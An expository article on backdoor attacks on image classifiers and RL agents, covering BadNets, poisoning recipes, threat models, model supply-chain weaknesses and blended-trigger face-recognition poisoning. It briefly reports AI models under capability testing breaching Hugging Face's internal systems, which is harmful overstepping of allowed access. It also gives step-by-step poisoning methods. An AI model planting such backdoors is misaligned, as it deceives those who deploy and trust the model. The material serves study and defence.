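# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers and their extension to sequential decision-making

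## What a backdoor is, in a classifier and in an agent

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger. When the trigger is absent, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so its owner has no obvious reason to distrust it. Research on backdoors began in earnest in 2017 with image classifiers, which assign a label to each image. It later spread to agents, which make a series of decisions in a changing environment.

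The usual example is a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored neural network to recognise American traffic signs, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. It classified stop signs with nothing on them almost as well as a normally trained network did.

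The term "backdoor" comes from software. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the attack with malicious code that gives extra privileges to anyone who types the attacker's password. Both are hidden, but the one in a network is harder to find by inspection. A programmer who reads the software may find the extra branch of code, whereas a network is a very large set of numbers, and the same numbers can serve both the intended task and the hidden one.

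### How a classifier learns, and why a test misses the backdoor

A classifier maps an input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and transforms it in steps called layers. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output aᵢ₋₁ by weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so its output is aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The last layer gives one probability per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the "confidence" in the stop-sign example.

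Nobody normally writes the weights by hand. A training algorithm finds them from a training set of images x₁, x₂, … with labels z₁, z₂, …. A loss function L puts a number on the gap between the network's output and the label, and the algorithm looks for parameters θ that make the total loss small:

θ* = arg min Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

This formula doesn't measure whether a label is true, or whether the network predicted it from the features a person would use. If several hundred training images contain a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", weights that connect the square with that label lower the loss, so the algorithm moves towards them. Tampering with training data in this way is called poisoning.

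Before using a network, its owner measures its accuracy on a validation set, which consists of images held out of training. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the owner accepts the network if this accuracy is at least a threshold a*. None of the validation images contains the trigger, so the test does not measure how the network behaves when the trigger is present, and adding more ordinary images would not help. Guessing the trigger is impractical as a general method, because even a greyscale patch of three by three pixels in a known corner can take 256⁹ forms, or about 5 × 10²¹.

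The two behaviours of a backdoored network are easier to understand as two separate networks. Gu and colleagues first imagine a normal classifier running beside a second network that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classifier's output whenever the second network detects it. An attacker usually cannot deliver this design, because the user has specified the architecture and would notice an additional network. The attacker needs weights that make the specified network do both jobs, and training on poisoned data is enough to produce them.

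### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a traffic-sign classifier on 10,000 images, and an attacker has put a yellow square on 300 of them and changed their labels to "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker alters, is 300/10,000 or 3%. (Some attackers add altered copies and leave the originals in place, as Gu and colleagues did with handwritten digits. A nominal rate of 10% then comes to one image in eleven, about 9.1% of the enlarged set.)

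The company has 1,000 test images, of which 300 show speed-limit signs. The table gives invented counts for this classifier and for one trained on unaltered data.

| Test | Images | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No square: correct label | 1,000 | 920 | 915 |
| Square on other signs: "speed limit" | 700 | 14 | 665 |
| Square on speed-limit signs: "speed limit" | 300 | 285 | 297 |

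Clean performance is how well the model does when no trigger is present. For a classifier, this is accuracy, here 920/1,000 = 92.0% for the model without a backdoor and 915/1,000 = 91.5% for the backdoored one. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label, here 665/700 = 95.0%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean performance.

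The calculation leaves out the bottom row because "speed limit" is the correct label for a speed-limit sign, so it doesn't show that an attack worked. Including those 300 images would raise the clean model's attack success rate from 14/700 (2.0%) to 299/1,000 (29.9%), even though nobody attacked that model.

Papers calculate attack success rate over different sets of test images, so their results are only roughly comparable. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that includes all test images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) explicitly excludes images from the target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) counts only images from a single source class, such as trucks that the attacker wants labelled as deer.

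An attack's success rate also has to be compared with how often a clean network makes the same mistake, which may be more than zero. Dey and Islam put a trigger on test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and showed them to networks trained on clean labels. The networks labelled 0.1% of the trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the dogs as cats, because dogs and cats are easy to confuse. If the success rate were 6% after an attempt to remove a backdoor, the backdoor would be completely gone for the dogs but would partly survive for the trucks.

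### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can be made to misclassify an image by adding a barely perceptible change, computed to maximise the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets tiny changes to thousands of pixels, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the output.

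No one had tampered with those networks. Adversarial examples need no attacker at training time, and they can arise even in untrained networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, the type long standard for images, with random weights. With probability at least 0.95, one short step along such a network's gradient flips its yes-or-no answer. The step is on the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, 1/√d is about 1.8%, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and a smooth non-linear function, so it does not cover every network in use.

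A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the model's training, but can then choose the trigger. Even a Post-it note can work, because the model is trained to respond to it. Someone who wants to fool a clean sign classifier with a sticker has to print whatever pattern that classifier happens to be weak against. The two kinds of attack can look alike. Researchers have found "universal" perturbations, single patterns that make a clean network misclassify many different images, much as a trigger does. The difference is whether someone tampered with the model's training. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties and treat them specially.

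In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes adversarial examples as attacks on a trained model. It describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. This description fits a trigger such as a patch that the attacker adds to an image. It fits less well when the trigger can appear without the attacker putting it there, which becomes a serious possibility with agents.

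Poisoning can also be used to make a model worse at everything, which is an older and cruder attack. NIST classifies this as an availability attack and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested both kinds of poisoning on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, using three simple classifiers and poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20%. In one condition they gave random images random wrong labels. In the other they put a 3×3-pixel white square in the corner of some images and relabelled those images as class 0.

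On the digits, wrong labels at a rate of 20% lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7.05 percentage points. The backdoor lowered it by 0.25 points and succeeded on 98.8% of triggered images. Across all conditions, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 96.7 to 100%. How much more visible wrong labels are than the backdoor depends on the classifier. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points on the digits from wrong labels (15 of the 2,000 test images) and at most 0.5 points from the backdoor, so an owner looking only at accuracy could have missed either attack with this classifier.

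Targeted poisoning falls between the two. The attacker wants the wrong answer on a few inputs chosen in advance, and uses no trigger that would cause the same effect on other inputs.

### Who can plant one

What an attacker can do depends on their role in producing the model. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker can see and change, and what the victim can check. Most work on classifiers gives the attacker one of three roles.

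An attacker has the most power when the victim hires it to train the network. Training takes a lot of computing, so in Gu and colleagues' main scenario the user sends a training set and a description of the network to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. The firm can add images, change labels, adjust the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand. But it must deliver the architecture the user requested, and the network must reach the required accuracy a* on validation images the firm has never seen.

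The publisher of a pretrained model has the same freedom at first but loses control once users download it. To save time, users fine-tune such models, meaning they continue training them on their own data, often for a different set of classes. The backdoor must survive this retraining. Since the publisher may not know the new classes, there may be no target label to aim for, so Gu and colleagues require only that the retrained network classify triggered inputs differently from an honestly trained one.

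An attacker who only contributes some of the training data has the least access. Chen and colleagues assume that this attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can add only a few examples. In their example, an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition door wants the system to misidentify an intruder as an employee with wide access. The company trains the model itself on its own machines. Some researchers restrict the contributor further. In a clean-label attack, every altered image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. Dey and Islam study the reverse case, in which the attacker changes labels but leaves every image unaltered.

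*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three routes into a model: its data, its code and its weights. Someone who writes a software library that the training program uses could attack through the code without being the trainer, publisher or contributor. The attacker's position also determines what evidence the victim has. A company with a dishonest contributor holds the poisoned images and could in principle find them, whereas a user who downloads a model may have only its weights.

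### Agents

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a game player or the controller of a robot. At each step, the agent receives an observation, updates any memory it keeps and chooses an action. The environment then changes in response and produces the next observation (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent, perhaps with noise. The policy, written π, is the function the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network much like the classifier above, but it outputs actions instead of classes.

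*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which uses "Trojan" and "backdoor" as synonyms, gives a small example. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid. The agent observes only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, and it can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each attempt is called an episode. The environment scores each step with a number called the reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the goal. If it reaches the goal at step t, the reward is 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the maximum number of steps allowed. With T = 100, the reward is 0.82 for arriving at step 20 and 0.46 for arriving at step 60.

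Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, there is a single reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. The reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a shorter route gives a higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, provided the rewards are bounded.

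The value function V_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. Value can differ greatly from reward. Stepping into the gap in the lava earns no reward, but the agent's new state has high value because the goal is now within reach. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls.

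The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (S, A, P, R, γ), which consists of the possible states S, the possible actions A, the probability P of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function R and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. When the agent cannot observe the whole state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations Ω and a rule O for how likely each one is.

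Ashcraft and colleagues also use a task that needs this second form. The agent starts in a room with either a key or a ball, goes down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end, where it can no longer see the first one. No policy that uses only the current observation can solve the task reliably, so the agent needs memory, which an attacker can also exploit. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, distinguishes instant triggers, which occur in a single step, from sequential triggers, which extend over several.

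The terms for classifiers also apply to agents, with some adjustment. The target label becomes a target action, and clean performance becomes the return in episodes without the trigger. Reinforcement learning uses no fixed set of labelled examples, and Ashcraft and colleagues remark that the dataset is in a sense the environment itself, so the poisoner alters observations, rewards or how the environment responds. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot change rewards, and defines the poisoning rate as the proportion of states in which the trigger appears during training.

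The attacker's possible positions also carry over from classifiers to agents. *PNAct* (2025), which studies agents trained under safety constraints, assumes a user who either outsources the training of a policy or downloads a trained one. A supplier of the simulator in which the agent trains is in a position similar to that of someone who contributes training data for a classifier.

Attack success is harder to define. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* counts the triggered steps at which the agent takes the target action. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, where an exact match is unrealistic, it uses the distance from the target instead. Ashcraft and colleagues count the episodes that end as the attacker intended. The step and episode counts can differ widely. An agent that takes the target action at nine out of ten triggered steps may still finish most episodes safely if it can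 correct each mistake, but beside the lava, one such step may be enough to end the episode as the attacker intended.

### Separate inputs and linked ones

Those counts differ because a classifier's inputs are separate, whereas an agent's actions help determine what it observes next. A classifier's answer for the fifth image has no effect on the sixth, and a tester can shuffle the test set without changing the success rate. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, actions affect immediate rewards "as well as future outcomes" (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

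There is a case in between, the contextual bandit. Murphy gives the example of a system that picks an advertisement for each web page: the choice changes the reward, but the next page arrives regardless. In a full decision process, the probability of a whole episode contains the policy once for every step:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

Changing π at one step can change the distribution of everything after it, even if the policy behaves normally from then on. Suppose a trigger appears for one step, just as the agent on the grid reaches the gap, and makes it turn left. At the next step the trigger is gone, but the agent faces a different block of squares and has to choose its next action from there.

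## The BadNets experiments on digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues studied the simpler case, in which a network classifies each input independently. They called a backdoored network a BadNet, and trained more than ninety of them to read handwritten digits and a handful to recognise traffic signs. A longer journal version followed in 2019. Much of the later research on classifiers uses the definitions and poisoning method from these experiments.

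### The attacker's two conditions

An honest trainer would return parameters θ*. The attacker returns different ones, θ_adv, which first have to pass the user's test:

A(F_θadv, D_valid) ≥ a*

Here A is accuracy on the user's validation set D_valid, and a* is the user's threshold.

The other condition concerns the trigger. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants for x. Then for every x with P(x) = 1,

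arg max F_θadv(x) = l(x) ≠ arg max F_θ*(x)

where "arg max" picks out the class with the highest probability. In words, whenever the trigger is present, the network gives the attacker's label, and an honestly trained network would have given a different one.

The label l(x) may depend on the input, so the attacker can choose a different wrong label for each kind of sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. P can in principle be any property of an input, but in the experiments it was always the presence of a small pattern on the image. The condition must hold for every triggered input, which trained networks usually don't achieve, so BadNets reports error rates.

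### Fitting three networks into one

For the digits, Gu and colleagues worked out their thought experiment of a separate trigger detector in more detail. Take two copies of an ordinary digit classifier and change the labels of the second copy to the ones the attacker wants. A third network looks only for the trigger, and it passes on the first copy's answer if the trigger is absent and the second copy's if it is present. Writing F for the ordinary classifier and G for the relabelled copy, the whole machine computes

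F_adv(x) = (1 − P(x)) · F(x) + P(x) · G(x)

The user fixes the architecture, so Gu and colleagues asked whether changing only the ordinary classifier's weights could produce the same outputs.

There is some reason to expect that a network can respond to a trigger and still classify clean digits correctly. A neuron (one of the numbers that a layer outputs) could have a large positive weight on a corner pixel and a bias that keeps its output at zero while that pixel is dark. A later layer could give this neuron a large weight towards the label 7. The neuron would then contribute nothing while the pixel is dark, and would make the network output 7 when the pixel is bright. This requires only one neuron out of hundreds. It is not enough if each digit should get a different wrong label, because the network then has to combine the trigger with information about which digit is in the image. Only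 an experiment could show whether ordinary training would find weights that do this.

### The poisoning recipe

The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a pattern that ordinary images do not contain. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of the digit images is always dark, so a bright pixel there cannot occur by accident.
2. Draw a share p of the training images at random.
3. Copy each of these images and stamp the pattern on the copy.
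4. Give each copy the label l(x).
5. Add the copies to the training set, keep the originals, and train the network.

In the notation that is now common, the stamping step is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · pattern

for each pixel separately. The mask m is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 everywhere else. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so for a trigger of one pixel the mask is 1 at a single position and 0 at the other 783, where x′ is the same as x. A mask value between 0 and 1 would make the pattern partly transparent.

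The training algorithm now minimises a loss with two parts:

Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ) + Σ L(F_θ(x′ⱼ), l(xⱼ))

The first sum is the one an honest trainer would use, and it keeps performance on clean images high. The second is over the stamped copies. The originals stay in the training set, so it contains the same handwritten 4 twice, once with a dark corner and the label 4, and once with a bright pixel there and the label 5. The pixel is the only difference between the two images, so the algorithm must find weights that respond to it to lower both sums.

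In some runs, the training error settled only after Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the number of images the algorithm processed at a time. An attacker who only contributes images cannot change these settings, so attacks with such limited access had to be tested in separate experiments.

### Handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a large output wherever the image patch resembles its pattern. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. When trained on clean data, this network classifies 99.5% of the test digits correctly.

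Gu and colleagues used either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. In their single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to label triggered images of one digit i as another digit j. They trained a network with the one-pixel trigger for each of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs (i, j).

All 90 attacks worked. The error rate on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network. The worst backdoored network therefore made 17 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the honestly trained one, and some did slightly better than it. On triggered images, an error means that the network failed to give the attacker's label. The highest error rate there was 0.09%, or one of the 1,135 test images of a 1, for the attack that turns a 1 into a 5.

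The all-to-all attack, in which every triggered digit i gets the label i + 1, is a harder test. The network cannot do this by favouring one label whenever the trigger pixel is bright, since it has to recognise a 4 before it can label it a 5. Its error was 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones, while a network trained without the backdoor had an error of 0.50% on clean images. Similar error rates would be expected if the backdoored network still recognises digits equally well and then shifts the label by one.

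Gu and colleagues also varied how many stamped images they added, testing poisoned shares of 10, 33 and 50%. As the share grew, the error on clean images rose and the error on triggered images fell, so the attacker has to trade one against the other. The attack succeeded even at 10%, the smallest share they tested. That still means stamping about 6,000 images, so the experiment gives little indication of how few would be enough.

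BadNets also examines the networks' first layer, which has only 16 filters of 5 × 5 weights, few enough to draw as pictures and inspect by eye. In the all-to-all networks, for both the single-pixel and the pattern trigger, some of these filters appeared to have specialised in detecting the trigger. Training had in effect built the separate detector from the thought experiment inside the permitted architecture.

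### Traffic signs

For a more realistic task, Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, photographed from cars. The network had to find the signs as well as classify them. They used Faster R-CNN, then one of the best systems for locating objects in images. Its first part, made of convolutional layers, extracts features from the whole image. The second uses these features to propose boxes that may contain a sign, and the third labels each box. Signs were labeled as stop, speed limit or warning signs.

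The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. The dataset records where each sign is, so Gu and colleagues could paste the sticker near the bottom of the sign and scale it to the sign's size. They had no record of the camera angle, so they ignored it. In the main attack, they gave stop signs with a sticker the label "speed limit". The table gives the results in per cent.

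| Network | Accuracy, all clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | not given |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The backdoored network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, whichever sticker was on them. A network without the backdoor also makes some mistakes on stickered signs, because the sticker hides part of the sign. But it correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it mistook at most 18.7% of them for speed-limit signs.

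The attack is more visible than the paper's summary suggests. Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, which is true for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points on average. On speed-limit signs, the bomb lowered accuracy by 12 points and the flower by 3.6, even though the flower network's average accuracy was slightly higher than the honestly trained network's. A user who checked accuracy class by class, and who knew what an honestly trained network would achieve, might well have been suspicious of the bomb version, but in the formal threat model the user checks only overall accuracy.

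All of these stickers were digitally added to existing photographs. To test whether a backdoor learned from such images also responds to a physical sticker, Gu and colleagues put a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it in daylight. The backdoor worked, but they tested only one sign on one occasion, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would succeed at different distances and angles or in different weather.

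In a second attack, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer. Gu and colleagues gave each stamped training image a randomly chosen incorrect label. With the yellow square present, the resulting network got 1.3% of the signs right. The honestly trained network got 82.0% of the same stickered signs right, down from 90.0% without stickers. A network guessing at random among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so to be right only 1.3% of the time, the backdoored network has to recognise the sign and avoid the correct label. This attack also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 86.4%, which is 3.6 points below the honestly trained network.

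The first-layer filters of the traffic-sign networks showed no obvious trigger detector. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. They found the detector in the last convolutional layer of the network with random labels by taking the difference between each neuron's average output on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active when the yellow square was present and otherwise inactive, while the sticker did not affect the rest. They proposed that a defender might look for parts of a network that never become active during validation, and later work on removing backdoors used this idea.

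### From American signs to Swedish ones

The trigger neurons matter most in transfer learning, when a user retrains a downloaded network for a related task. In the experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network, the one with random labels, and adapts it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers as they are and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. People commonly adapted networks this way, reasoning that edges, colours and shapes are useful for recognising any kind of sign.

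The Swedish network derived from the backdoored American network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from an American network without a backdoor. When the signs had a yellow square on them, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the first Swedish network and 70.2% for the second.

The backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. When the sticker appeared, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's fell by 2.5, so the backdoor accounted for about 11 points of the drop.

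The way networks learn suggests why the backdoor still had some effect after retraining. The trigger neurons are in layers that the user does not retrain, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that they still fire for the yellow square on a Swedish sign. Retraining changes each weight in proportion to the output of the neuron it comes from. No Swedish training image contains the trigger, so the trigger neurons stay inactive and the weights leading out of them stay close to their random initial values. When the trigger appears, these neurons send a strong signal through the nearly untrained weights, which disrupts the classification. If this explanation is right, more clean Swedish images would not have helped the user much.

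Gu and colleagues then made the disturbance larger. They multiplied the weights and biases feeding the trigger neurons by a factor k before publishing the American network. The network's non-linear function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so this multiplies the neurons' own output by k. The user then retrains as before. These are the accuracies on Swedish signs, in per cent:

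| Network | Clean signs | Signs with a yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy drop of 25% when the trigger is present. This figure is for the version with k = 20 rather than the plain backdoor. That version scores 45.1% on stickered signs, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The plain backdoor scores 8.6 points below the honest network on the same signs.

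Amplification also reduced clean accuracy, by 3% according to the paper's text but by more according to its table. At k = 20, clean accuracy is 4.4 points below that of the honest network and 6.6 points below that of the backdoored network without amplification. A user who adapts a single downloaded model has nothing to compare it with and may conclude that Swedish signs are hard to classify. Gu and colleagues do not report how accurately the amplified networks classify American signs, which a careful user might test before retraining.

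The falling clean accuracy also shows that the neurons respond a little to ordinary signs. If their output were zero on clean images, multiplying it by 20 or 100 would change nothing. The hidden task is therefore well but not completely separated from the intended one, and an attacker who amplifies the neurons too much makes the network worse at both.

### What the experiments leave open

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is a toy benchmark, and the sign networks had to distinguish first three classes and then five. The results don't show how the attack behaves with a thousand classes and millions of images. Each traffic-sign result also comes from a single trained network, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

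The experiments assume a strong attacker, who chose the images and their labels and adjusted the training settings when a run failed. In the transfer experiment, the attacker also edited the weights directly, and the user retrained only the last layers. Retraining the convolutional layers too might have changed the trigger neurons, but the paper doesn't test how much of the backdoor would have remained.

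### How pretrained models reach their users

The transfer attack also works only if a victim downloads the backdoored model, so Gu and colleagues looked at how people got their models. A popular source in 2017 was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 networks for the Caffe deep-learning software. By the time of the journal version, it listed 44. A typical entry led to a short page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gave a hash and a link to the weights on another server. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

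An attacker could edit the wiki to point to a backdoored model, break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file on its way to the user if the connection was unencrypted. Users can detect a replaced file by comparing its hash with the listed one, but 20 of the 27 GitHub pages that the Model Zoo linked to gave no hash. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, probably because the publisher had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. None of the 25 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Caffe came with a script that checked hashes automatically, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models. Keras, another widely used library, had a bug that made it skip the comparison, so it still loaded a model after Gu and colleagues replaced the listed hash with zeros.

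A hash does not protect against someone who edits the wiki, since that person can list the hash of the backdoored file. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that repositories use digital signatures, which let a user check that a file comes unaltered from the holder of a particular key.

Model sharing has since grown much larger, and most open models now sit on one site, Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November 2026. The earlier routes of attack have modern counterparts. Programs fetch a Hugging Face model by its publisher's name and its own name, and Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register a publisher's name after its owner had deleted the account. They registered such names, uploaded their own models under the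 old model names, and got Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to run them. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose publisher has disappeared.

The server itself is also a target. In July 2026 an intruder reached part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said the intruder was a set of AI models it was testing for hacking ability, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

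In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for model signatures. According to OpenSSF, an industry body, NVIDIA signs all of its own models that it hosts in its catalogue, and the foundation has built a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub. Signing is less common on open hubs, where publishers rarely sign a complete release, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes checking signatures on download as still manual.

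Few users seem to do that job. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that security scanners had publicly flagged, for example because the file can run hidden code when a program loads it. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in the code of at least one open-source project. They found no check of a model's origin in the recurring patterns of code around these models. The finding is much the same as the mismatched hash in the Model Zoo nine years earlier, but on a larger scale.

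The malicious models found on Hugging Face mostly carried ordinary malware. A fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of the site's trending list in 2026 with about 244,000 downloads, many of them probably faked. Its loading script installed a program that steals passwords and other data (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). Düzgün found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Some had a Windows program hidden at the end of the model file. Others had a malicious chat template, a small program that formats the conversation for the model. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction to download and run a script. That phrase works much like a trigger, but nobody had trained the response into the weights.

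Because Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, it doesn't show that backdoors in weights are rare. The accompanying tool leaves the weights unchanged when it cleans a file, so a BadNets-style backdoor would remain intact.

A signature would not reveal a backdoor either. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that someone who has put a backdoor into a file can sign it just as validly as an honest publisher. They studied quantized models, which are copies with less precise weights that fit on ordinary computers and often come from a third party instead of the original developer. One remedy is for an outsider to repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical, but none of 198 popular repositories recorded enough about the conversion to do this from the record alone. Even where possible, the check establishes only that the copy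 is faithful to the weights that went in. If those weights already contained a backdoor, repeating an honest conversion would reproduce the published file exactly, and the check would pass.

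## Poisoning by an attacker who can only add training images

A company that trains its own model doesn't have to trust anyone else's weights, but it still has to trust the sources of its training data. Chen and colleagues studied what an attacker can do by adding a few images to that data without seeing the model or any of the company's other images. In the BadNets digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had added at least one stamped image for every ten originals, far more than an insider could hide.

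Chen and colleagues attacked DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network. They took about 600,000 frames of 1,283 people from YouTube videos and set some aside for making poisoned images, so that the simulated attacker used none of the original training images. After training on clean images, the network identified the right person in 97.83% of test images. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the target label with a confidence above 0.85, since a real door lock would probably require a minimum confidence.

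### One photograph as the trigger

The narrowest attack by Chen and colleagues uses a single photograph as the trigger, which they call a key. The attacker makes five copies, adds a random number between −5 and 5 to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 255), and labels all five as the person to impersonate. In one run, they labeled a photograph of Kevin Satterfield "Louisa Baileche". After training, they tested the network on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. Across ten repetitions of the experiment, the network gave the target label every time, and its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50 and 97.85%.

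Five images in 600,000 is a poisoning rate of about 0.0008%. The attack is easier than this rate suggests, because the average person in the dataset has only about 470 images, so the five make up roughly 1% of the images with the target label. The network also has little to learn, because the poisoned images and the test images are almost identical. The result doesn't show that the network would mistake a photograph of the same man in a different light or pose for Louisa Baileche.

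### A pattern blended into the image

A trigger that works for many people has to be a pattern that can go on any face. Chen and colleagues blended one into the whole image:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here x is a photograph, k is a pattern of the same size, and α is the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. This formula is the BadNets stamping formula with the mask equal to α at every pixel. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern, it becomes 120 with α = 0.2. With α = 0.02 it becomes 102, a change too small to see.

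The attacker can use one blend ratio, α, for the poisoned training images and another during the attack. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for a pattern of random coloured noise blended into the training images at α = 0.2.

| Images added | Poisoning rate | α = 0.1 in use | α = 0.2 in use | α = 0.5 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.019% | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| 230 | 0.038% | 5.1 | 74.7 | 99.9 |
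| 577 | 0.096% | 6.8 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| 1,154 | 0.19% | 14.2 | 93.2 | 100 |

A stronger pattern helps the attacker more than extra images do. With 115 images, increasing the pattern's strength from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the success rate from 54% to 97%. Using ten times as many images while keeping the strength at 0.2 raises it only to 93%.

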